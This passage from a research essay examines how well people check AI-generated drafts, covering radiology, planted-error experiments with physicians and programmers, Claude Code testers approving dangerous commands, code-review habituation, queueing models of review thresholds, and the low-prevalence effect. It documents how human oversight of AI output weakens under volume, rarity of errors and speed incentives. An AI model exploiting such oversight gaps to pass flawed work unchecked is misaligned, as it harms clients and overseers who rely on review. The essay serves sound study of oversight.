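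The study also does not show that the chest radiologists were more accurate. The researchers lacked full information about patients' later health, so they could not tell whether dismissing the breast tool's marks did any harm. In one case, a radiologist recalled a patient over an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged it benign a week later. Taking the tool's result seriously might have spared her the extra imaging, though only her later health could confirm that the area was benign.

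Later research in other hospitals also finds that staff decide case by case how to treat AI results. *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, a study of two Danish hospitals, found that radiology staff develop new expertise by learning when to trust, question or override a suggestion. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On Organizational Routines In Healthcare* (Abaspur, Guse and Sunyaev, 2026), a study of the radiology department at a German university hospital, found that AI increased the variation in how people carried out routine work, and that radiologists then had to resolve this variation.

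### Argumentation labor and liability

In *Invisible Labor of Argumentation*, S.G. and Lyytinen (2026) call this extra reasoning argumentation labor, which they define as the thinking and communicating that people must do to judge a machine's reasoning. They regard it as the cognitive successor to articulation work. They spent 16 months in a radiology department that used 17 AI models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Some models sorted cases by urgency, some supported a diagnosis and others gave a second opinion.

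The idea builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim needs grounds, a warrant that explains why the grounds support it, and an account of what would rebut it. Suppose an AI tool circles a white spot on a lung scan. The circle is a claim that the spot is a nodule, and the spot itself is the grounds. The radiologist has to supply the missing warrant and rebuttal. The warrant might be that round spots which end abruptly from one image to the next are usually nodules, and the rebuttal might be that a spot which continues through the neighbouring images is probably a blood vessel.

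S.G. and Lyytinen identify four forms of this labor: reconstructive, comparative, adjudicative and integrative. Going by the names, Dr. F did all four with the two marks in the earlier study. Dr. F worked out what the tool had probably reacted to, compared that with the first reading, decided that the marks showed normal bone, and carried the decision into the diagnosis. This took a few moments, and the report would record only the diagnosis.

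Radiologists also carry what S.G. and Lyytinen call asymmetric liability, meaning that the professional is responsible for the result even though the machine supplies part of the reasoning. The radiology news site AuntMinnie's article *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* reports that vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. Radiologists are responsible for the mistake whether they accept a wrong mark or reject a correct one. One of the chest radiologists gave this as the reason for still looking closely at every case: "you're still responsible".

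Liability may also help explain why radiologists have kept their position better than translators. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, although regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for the field and a few medical systems could work without a physician reading the image. A hospital that removes the radiologist has to find someone else to take responsibility, whereas a translation agency can usually pay a freelancer less per word and the freelancer is still responsible for the text. Demand for scans and the shortage of trained doctors probably matter as well.

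### What carries over to checking AI drafts

Office workers rarely earn a rate per word, so the translators' discount does not apply to them directly, but the reasoning behind it can. A client who learns that a first draft now takes minutes may ask for a lower fee, and a manager may set a higher quota, both based on drafting time. If checking takes longer than they assumed, the person who checks has to make up the extra time, as the translator into Italian did.

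Radiologists' experience applies best to work where a professional forms an independent view before seeing the AI's answer. In the hospital, the difference between their own reading and the AI's gave radiologists something to investigate. Someone who starts from an AI draft, as a post-editor does, usually has no first reading of their own, so they may have no difference to notice. Lebovitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to critical judgements where errors have serious consequences, and exclude tasks such as grammatical editing. A contract summary or a legal opinion falls within those limits, but many routine emails do not.

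Translators can check their work against a complete source text that runs parallel to the translation, which most people checking AI drafts cannot do. Translation software shows the two side by side, segment by segment, so a missing sentence leaves a visible gap. A lease summary also has a source, but a ten-page summary cannot match the whole file line by line, so an omission leaves no visible gap.

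Later results can often show whether a diagnosis from a scan was right. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and next year's images can show whether a spot has grown. Radiologists do not always learn these results, but a hospital could collect them and compare them with what the radiologist and the AI each concluded.

Many memos can't be checked against a source text or a later test. Suppose an AI tool drafts a memo recommending that a company open an office in one city instead of another. A reviewer can check the rents and salaries against published figures, but no document contains the right recommendation. If the company follows the advice and the office does badly, the cause may be the choice of city, the manager or a recession, and nobody will see how an office in the other city would have done. A reviewer could approve such memos for ten years without learning which ones they should have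 sent back.

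## Does checking weaken under volume and deadline pressure?

People who rarely learn which drafts they should have sent back are unlikely to notice when they start checking less. Some do notice when a deadline forces them to check less. For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four people from different teams at a 28-hour hackathon, an event where people build software under a tight deadline. No team had rules about AI, but all four said they checked or adjusted its output before using it. One, a computer science student, normally gave AI small tasks so that each result was short enough to work through. At the hackathon the student "had to let it write a bigger chunk of code" and afterwards worried about being unable to explain every detail.

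Zhou and colleagues write that participants in general did this under pressure, but only this student reported it. Another participant's team still went through the code line by line. A third participant, a software engineer working on data science, often could not tell whether the output was right, and more time might not have helped. The judges also scored teams partly on how skilfully they used AI, so the student may have had another reason to hand over larger tasks.

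Discussions of AI oversight often combine three claims that need different evidence. Suppose an analyst receives a weekly lease summary that cites forty clauses. An analyst who always opens five of them checks little, but checking has not declined. If the analyst opened ten in January and opens five in June, checking has declined over time. If the analyst opens ten on a quiet day and two in the hour before a deadline, deadline pressure has reduced checking.

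| Claim | Evidence that would show it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| People check little | Reviewers miss errors that researchers planted | Well, by several experiments in medicine and programming |
| People check less over time | The same reviewers, followed for months on work of similar difficulty | Fairly well within one sitting, thinly over months |
| People check less under pressure | Reviewers randomly given more work or less time | Weakly, mostly by people's own accounts and by code review records |

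### How many planted errors people miss

In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes as a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on Covid vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. One physician corrected all four.

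Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An employer who counts edits as evidence of checking would have considered these physicians careful. Afterwards, most of the physicians were satisfied with the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

The simulation probably exaggerates how many faulty drafts reach patients, because clinicians often ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports that use was low in live pilots and that clinicians almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them.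 But low use does not show that clinicians check the drafts they do use. They may discard one draft because it is too long and send another with a mistake in it.

Training did not protect another group of physicians from errors in AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately introduced errors into the recommendations for three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with sound recommendations. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

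The gap on the faulty cases was presumably about twice as large, because both groups received sound recommendations on the other three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. The trial shows that wrong advice lowers physicians' scores, but it did not count how many errors they noticed. A physician could have doubted a recommendation, looked further and still reached the wrong diagnosis.

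An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested how far experience helps radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, and even very experienced ones rated only 45.5% correctly.

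*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent, a system that writes and changes code by itself. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

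In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better sign of whether they had caught it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. They also went longer without typing when they fixed it, which fits with stopping to read or think. Participants who rated themselves as more thorough than usual on a task generally were, but those who gave themselves high ratings on every task had not necessarily checked more than colleagues who gave low ones. This is a reason for caution with surveys that ask people how carefully they check.

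The largest experiment had the worst result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user to approve each command before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the tool and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic had an interest in a low number, because it published the figure to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. But missing a clearly dangerous command is a more basic failure than missing an obscure defect.

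None of these experiments shows how well reviewers would have checked drafts written by people. If physicians miss outdated vaccination advice just as often when a colleague wrote it, the problem is with reviewing in general, and AI adds to it mainly by supplying more drafts. The catch rates also depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose. In the programming study, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another.

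### What approvals and edits reveal

Records of real use cover far more people, but they rarely show whether the output contained an error. Claude Code users approve 97% of the tool's requests to run a command. Anthropic concludes that many do so by reflex, but most commands are probably harmless, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans in which the tool sets out what it intends to do. They evidently do examine some of what they are asked to approve, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

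The 97% also covers only requests that users still see. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the tool to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests off.

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from office work. In the study, 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources handled a simulated problem, such as a customer's demand for a discount, and explained their reasoning. An AI model then turned each person's answers into about 15 short points of professional knowledge, which participants could correct before deciding whether to share them. Fifteen people removed at least one point and four edited at least one. In total, participants removed about 27 of roughly 900 points, or 3%.

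These people were reviewing an account of their own reasoning from minutes earlier, so they were better placed than most reviewers to find mistakes. However, Song and colleagues planted no errors, and if the model summarised people accurately, 3% may be about right. The study tested willingness to share knowledge, and reviewing the points was only one step in it. Most people left the AI-written points as they were, which both careful and careless reviewers would do with a good summary.

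### Whether checking declines over time

Anthropic's experiment suggests that checking weakens within a single session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more ordinary requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 or more requests may have been clicking through them faster from the start.

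Dissanayake and colleagues tested for the opposite effect, in which a mistake makes people more careful. In some tasks the agent's code failed the automatic tests, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants caught about two in five hidden defects whether or not they had already seen such a failure in that round of tasks. Timing seemed to matter, though. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. This drop fits a remark from one of the 12 AI users the researchers had interviewed beforehand: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Only six people did the tasks in that second order, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

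An older experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua supports the same conclusion. Recruiters who received better AI recommendations put less effort into their own judgement than those who received worse ones. The experiment did not follow people over time, but an employer whose tools improve every few months moves its staff from the group with worse AI to the group with better AI.

Checking can also improve during a session. Participants in the programming study fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Learning that they had missed defects may have made them look harder, though familiarity with the set-up may also explain some of the gain.

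Studies lasting an hour or two are weak evidence of how people check work over a year in a job, and few follow the same reviewers for longer. Most of the longer studies are of software development, where each review leaves a record. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they asked for changes less often, and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Code changes also waited 3.5 times as long for a review.

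Several obvious explanations do not fit. The typical change did not get smaller, approval rose with each reviewer's own experience and not simply with the date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. *Habituation at the Gate* attributes the pattern to habit under a growing workload. But reviewers may have had less to object to because they had learned which tasks the agent does well and stopped giving it the others, or had written better instructions for it. Comment counts cannot distinguish a reviewer who found nothing wrong from one who did not look, and nobody planted errors in these projects to see whether reviewers would catch them.

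Users of Claude Code also hand over more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. They had shifted from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong, so fewer approvals did not necessarily mean less checking. Whether they catch more or fewer errors this way depends on how many errors look wrong, and the hidden defects in the programming study were designed not to.

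Review of code changes written by AI agents has become more common, according to an analysis of many software projects in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Early in the period studied, people merged over half of these changes into the shared code without any review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written changes. Projects seem to have started holding agents to the rules that already applied to people. But the records don't show how thorough the reviews were, and agents' changes reached the shared code faster than human ones in every month.

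### Whether volume reduces checking

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, respondents reported more pressure from the number of changes, and 60.7% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, including 25.9% who called them a major one. Many reviewers now use AI to keep up, and 82% of the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues had used it to help them review. They reported slightly more difficulty with the volume than the others did, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use AI.

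Reviewers' scrutiny per line of code has fallen in at least one large group of projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%. By the end of that period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the starting rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the others.

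These figures are consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of attention. If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and reviewers make between 36% and 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments stays roughly the same or rises by up to a third, assuming that people review the same share of the code as before. Some of the fall in comments per line may also come from AI review tools rather than weaker checking. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 93% had seen such a tool comment on changes they were reviewing, and a person has less to add when a tool has already pointed out a problem such as a missing test.

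The best evidence against a decline in checking comes from a company that had set its developers a "2x" mandate. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), AI-written changes there drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review into the shared code. Reviewers at this company were clearly not approving AI-written code without checking it. But because the comparison is between two kinds of change in the same month, it would miss a decline that affected both, as happened in the GitHub projects.

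Other figures from the company suggest that reviewing did not keep pace. The number of changes per developer rose to 1.8 times its earlier level, while the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. Developers later reversed 1.4 times as many changes as before, so the share of changes reversed fell by about a fifth. The errors that people discovered, at least, did not become more common per change. The delays did get worse, and late in the period the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, which left many changes with no human check.

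In code review, volume and experience also grow together. A reviewer who has checked 200 AI-written changes has usually done so over the same months in which the queue got longer. *Habituation at the Gate* could separate the effect of experience from that of time passing, but not the effect of growing used to the agent from that of a heavier daily workload.

### Whether deadlines reduce checking

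Reports that deadlines weaken checking are common and consistent. Some of the workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues blamed a lack of time, and Tate and Yang's panellists described reviewers who "let it go". One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said of rushed work, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." Another said that when really busy, they might not notice they had stopped paying attention. If that is common, self-reports will miss some of the effect. They may also overstate it, because a deadline is a more acceptable reason to give than boredom.

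Pressure does not always weaken checking. The chest radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues watched had a heavy workload and still investigated the AI tool's marks.

Experiments have studied related questions but have not answered this one. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, randomly gave 393 people 10 or 30 minutes to decide a civic question from documents of varying trustworthiness and justify the decision in an essay. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only near the end, and some not at all. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began without it, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones.

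In the experiment, people who began alone wrote much better essays when they had 30 minutes instead of 10. People who had the chatbot from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes, and they remembered the documents less well than those who had worked alone first. If they had spent that time comparing the chatbot's answer with the documents, their essays should have improved more. The experiment did not measure checking directly, but its results suggest that a manager who moves a deadline back by a day may get no more checking from staff who start with an AI draft.

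Checking less under pressure can be a sensible choice. The people given 10 minutes had no time to read everything, and the chatbot's version was better than what they could produce alone. Checking less is more dangerous when the output contains an error that matters, as in the physicians' trial. But everyone in that trial had the same 75 minutes, so it did not test the effect of a shorter limit.

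*Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes the design of an experiment on time pressure, but no results have been published. Participants will do a literature review using AI output that contains invented citations and misleading conclusions, under different levels of time pressure, while the software logs what they do to verify it. The experiment will test a deadline in a single task, not a workload that grows every month. Testing a growing workload would mean randomly giving some reviewers in an ordinary office more drafts than others for several months, planting a few known errors in both groups' work, and having someone catch every planted error before it reached a client.

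## Why would a careful reviewer check less as work piles up?

Such a trial could show that reviewers check less when drafts pile up, but it would not show why. Reviewers may become complacent, but an alert and conscientious reviewer may also check less, because an hour spent on one draft delays every draft behind it.

### A queue of drafts

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in *Queue & AI*. They treat a team as a single counter with one line of tasks. Tasks arrive at random times, and the team handles them one at a time.

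A task that the team does by hand takes an hour on average. With AI, drafting takes almost no human time, but a reviewer spends half an hour checking the draft. In 15% of cases an error escapes the check and the team has to repair the damage. The human time for an AI draft is therefore the review time plus the chance of an escaped error times the average repair time. Bartolucci and Vivo's average of 0.85 hours implies that a repair takes about 2.33 hours:

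0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours

AI saves nine minutes a task on average, but few tasks take close to the average time. Of every 100 drafts, 85 take half an hour each and the other 15 take nearly three hours each.

This unevenness makes other tasks wait longer. A new task is more likely to arrive during a three-hour job than during a half-hour one, simply because long jobs fill more of the day. It then also has longer to wait until the team is free. The length of a job counts twice, so the formula for the average wait, which dates from the early 1930s, uses the square of the time each task takes:

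average wait = (arrivals per hour × average squared task time) ÷ (2 × share of time the team is free)

The average squared time is 1.10 for manual work and 1.63 for AI drafts. If 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, the manual team is free half the time, and a task waits 0.5 × 1.10 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 0.55 hours. The team with AI is free 57.5% of the time, but a task waits 0.5 × 1.63 ÷ (2 × 0.575) = 0.71 hours.

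| Tasks per hour | Manual team busy | Average wait, manual | AI team busy | Average wait, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.55 hours | 43% | 0.71 hours |
| 0.76 | 76% | 1.74 hours | 65% | 1.75 hours |
| 0.9 | 90% | 4.95 hours | 77% | 3.11 hours |

The two teams' waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Below that rate both teams have time to spare, so saving nine minutes a task matters less than the occasional three-hour job. Above it the manual team has so little free time that the nine minutes matter more. At 1.1 tasks an hour the manual team would fall further behind every day, and it would have to use AI for at least 61% of its tasks to keep up.

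AI's disadvantage at arrival rates below 0.76 an hour is smaller than it looks, because these waits don't include the time spent on the task. When that time is included, a task takes 1.55 hours from arrival to completion by hand and 1.56 hours with AI if tasks arrive at 0.5 an hour. The AI route in this example never takes more than about a minute longer at any arrival rate. The example shows that a team can save time on the average task and still have a longer queue, but it gives little reason to think that AI slows offices down.

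A rise in volume has a much larger effect. If a team that handled 0.5 tasks an hour by hand starts to receive 0.9 AI drafts an hour, the average wait grows from 0.55 hours to 3.11 hours, even though each task takes the team less time.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that the number of outputs times the review time each one needs cannot exceed the reviewers' available time. When output grows faster than the staff, the time per output has to shrink. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. This is some of the best evidence that less time weakens review in real work, though people, not AI, wrote the applications.

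### When a draft is worth checking

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer spends half an hour on every draft. In practice, reviewers can often tell from a quick look that some drafts are riskier than others. Vague citations, a missing calculation or an unusual request are all reasons to look harder. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore work out which drafts a reviewer should check if the aim is to keep the combined cost of delays and errors as low as possible. The answer is a review threshold, a level of risk below which the reviewer lets a draft through unchecked:

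threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (review effectiveness × cost of an escaped error)

Extra checking delays everything else in the queue, and the total delay grows as the queue gets longer. Review effectiveness is the rate at which checking removes risk. For example, at a rate of 2 per hour, half an hour of checking removes about 63% of the risk that a draft contains an error.

In one example, two workflows each receive 0.75 drafts an hour, but risky drafts are more common in the second. Risky drafts take longer to check and lead to more repairs, so the average wait grows from 0.75 hours in the first to 1.76 in the second. This raises the cost of reviewer time from 0.426 to 1.316. The cost of an escaped error is 2 in both, so the chance of error below which a reviewer lets a draft through unchecked rises from 0.106 to 0.329.

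Drafts above the threshold also get less review time. The best review time is ln(draft risk / threshold) / review effectiveness. A draft with a 50% chance of an error gets about 46 minutes in the first workflow and 13 in the second. After review, the chance that an error remains is about 11% in the first and 33% in the second. A draft with a 30% chance of an error gets 31 minutes in the first and none in the second.

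The reviewers in the two workflows are equally skilled and careful. Their thresholds differ only because more drafts in the second team's queue contain errors, which leads that team to check a given draft less.

Bartolucci and Vivo chose the model's parameters for illustration and have no field data. Nobody has measured a threshold in a real office. Their example varies the riskiness of the drafts but not their number. They expect a higher arrival rate to raise the threshold too, but warn that it may not, because reviewers who check less also shorten the queue. The model also assumes that reviewers judge each draft's risk correctly and care as much about an error that hurts a client as about one that hurts themselves.

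### Errors that are rare and hard to predict

A reviewer with no queue may also check less because the tool has improved. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculated how long a reviewer should spend on a draft to minimize total time, including time later spent on missed errors. In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair, but ten hours to deal with if the reviewer misses it. Checking is then worthwhile whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

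The best choice is to spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than a minute if 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of the drafts that go out still contain errors, because the reviewer stops when further checking is no longer worth the time. By this reasoning, a better tool makes the work faster but not more accurate until errors become so rare that the reviewer can stop checking.

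The reviewer needs to know the error rate to decide how much to check. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that 1% do. Compared with a reviewer who knows the true rate, this reviewer spends about 12 minutes less on each draft and lets ten times as many errors through. After counting the time someone spends dealing with those errors, the net loss is about 33 minutes a draft.

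Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, which isn't direct evidence about people. An AI model checked financial briefs against company filings and could look up any of the nine figures in each. When it was told the true error rate, 30% of drafts, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them.

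People who check AI output rarely know its error rate, and that rate is hard to guess from experience with current models. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

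A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model will get a similar question right next week. This also undermines the review threshold, which a reviewer can use only if risky drafts look risky. The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions built from ones that some model had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading pictures, which matters less for a written contract.

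### Why people miss rare errors

Feigh compared people checking AI output with airport screeners, who miss rare threats more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites a study that found the effect in trained radiologists too, so experience does not remove it.

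Asking more people may not help either, because they tend to make the same mistake. In an image-labelling experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining people's answers usually reduced errors. But when only 10% of the images contained the target, individuals in one version of the experiment missed more than half of those images, and combining their answers raised the miss rate.

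A higher miss rate does not necessarily mean that more errors get through. The table applies the two miss rates from the 2005 experiment to 1,000 drafts.

| | Errors common | Errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 500 | 10 |
| Share of errors missed | 7% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 465 | 7 |
| Errors that escape | 35 | 3 |

The reviewer with the better tool misses more than four times as large a share of errors, yet lets through 3 errors instead of 35. Even if that reviewer caught nothing, only 10 would get through. Clients are better off with that reviewer unless the few remaining errors are much more damaging or the firm produces many more drafts. With 10,000 drafts and the same rates, 30 errors would get through, almost as many as with the worse tool.

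A manager who looks only at caught errors would see them fall from 465 to 7. They would see the same fall if the tool had stayed the same and the reviewer had almost stopped reading. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that an institution can observe and react only to the errors that somebody detects.

Most studies of the low-prevalence effect use images, not documents. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before reporting one, but were not reliably worse at telling targets from everything else. A reviewer behaving this way might see that a notice period looks odd but decide that it is probably fine because it nearly always is.

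The effect was stronger when researchers told people after every image whether they had been right, and it disappeared in some experiments without feedback. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Office reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate how strongly the effect applies to their work. Smaller studies also tended to find larger effects, possibly because researchers published striking results more readily than weak ones.

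On the other hand, the miss rates in experiments with planted errors may be too low. In the experiments with patient messages and mammograms, more than a fifth of the drafts or suggestions were wrong. Such frequent errors probably kept the doctors more alert than they would be in ordinary work, where far fewer drafts contain a serious error.

People may also miss rare targets because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. A reviewer might miss the odd notice period because their mind wandered, or see it and dismiss it, and the approved document would look the same.

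### When speed pays and errors surface elsewhere

Managers see the same day how quickly someone finishes a draft, but they may learn of an error in it months later, from another department or a client, if at all. A reviewer who approves drafts quickly therefore looks productive long before anyone can tell whether the approvals were sound.

Lijo describes two imaginary analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst spent 28 fewer minutes but left the two wrong figures in the brief, and whoever finds them will have to spend time on them.

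Something similar happened in an experiment with consultants that Lijo reanalysed. The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Lijo calculates that the tool was worth using for this task only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the tool too much, or they may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had no consequences for them. Lijo notes that the published data fit either explanation.

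Current models would probably do better on the task, but a firm that counts only time would still reward the faster group. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, an AI draft takes 0.85 hours of human time in total. If a client or another department does the repairs, the reviewing team will record half an hour and believe that AI has halved its work, when the total has fallen by only 15%.

Rewards for speed can be included in the review threshold by changing only the cost of an escaped error. Suppose an error costs the firm 2, as in the example, but the reviewer feels only a quarter of that because the client never complains to the reviewer directly. If the cost of reviewer time stays at 0.426, the reviewer's threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.426. That is higher than the 0.329 threshold in the workflow with more risky drafts, even though this reviewer's queue has not grown. Reviewers could therefore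 check very little even without a backlog.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Some workers say quotas or deadlines keep them from checking, and recipients complain about colleagues who pass on unchecked drafts. But researchers have not yet shown that the same people check more when their employer stops rewarding speed or starts tracing errors back to them.

### Telling the explanations apart

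All three explanations predict that reviewers will let more errors through, but they differ in what would help reviewers catch them. If the queue is the cause, reviewers should check more on quiet days, but if the rarity of errors is the cause, extra time may not be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also led to more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference between studies with and without time limits, although they cite one study in which forced delays did help.

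| Change in the office | If the queue is the cause | If rare errors are the cause | If rewards for speed are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The queue gets shorter | Reviewers check more | Little change | Little change |
| More drafts contain errors | They check a given draft less | They miss a smaller share of errors | Little change |
| The firm traces escaped errors to the reviewer | Little change | Some improvement, if errors then seem more common | Reviewers check more |

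The most useful test would vary how many drafts contain errors, because the queue and rarity explanations predict opposite results when errors become more common. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same number of drafts, including the same twenty faulty ones. Among the remaining drafts, 1% would contain an error in one group and 20% in the other. Both groups would repair any errors that came back.

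If the second group caught more of the twenty, rarity would be the more likely cause. If it caught fewer, the extra repairs probably lengthened its queue and raised its threshold. If both groups caught the same number, the result would be harder to interpret because the two effects could have cancelled out, so the researchers would have to vary the number of drafts separately.

A record of which sources each reviewer opened would also help distinguish these explanations. Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer approves a draft without opening the lease, and so does a reviewer who is rewarded for speed. A reviewer who opens the right clause and still approves the wrong notice period fits the low-prevalence effect or a wandering mind better. The record would not be enough on its own, since rare targets may also make people stop searching sooner.

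Many document systems already record when a reviewer opened a draft and when they approved it, so a firm could compare the same person's review times on busy and quiet days. Shorter reviews on busy days would fit the queue explanation, though drafts may also be simpler on those days. To learn whether reviewers miss more errors in shorter reviews, the firm would have to know which drafts contained errors before review.

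## How closely have AI-written news articles been edited since 2023?

Since 2023, readers, rival journalists and unions have repeatedly found errors in AI-written news articles that an editor should have caught. In some cases the publisher had told readers that its staff reviewed the text. Nominal editing is publishing AI-written text under an editor's name or a promise of human review, with little or no editing. Most firms seldom learn which approved drafts contained errors, but news publishers find out more often because anyone can compare a published article with its sources.

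*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept for the trade publication Press Gazette, includes many of the known editing failures. Because it collects only failures, it shows how editing fails but not how often.

### CNET's 77 explainers

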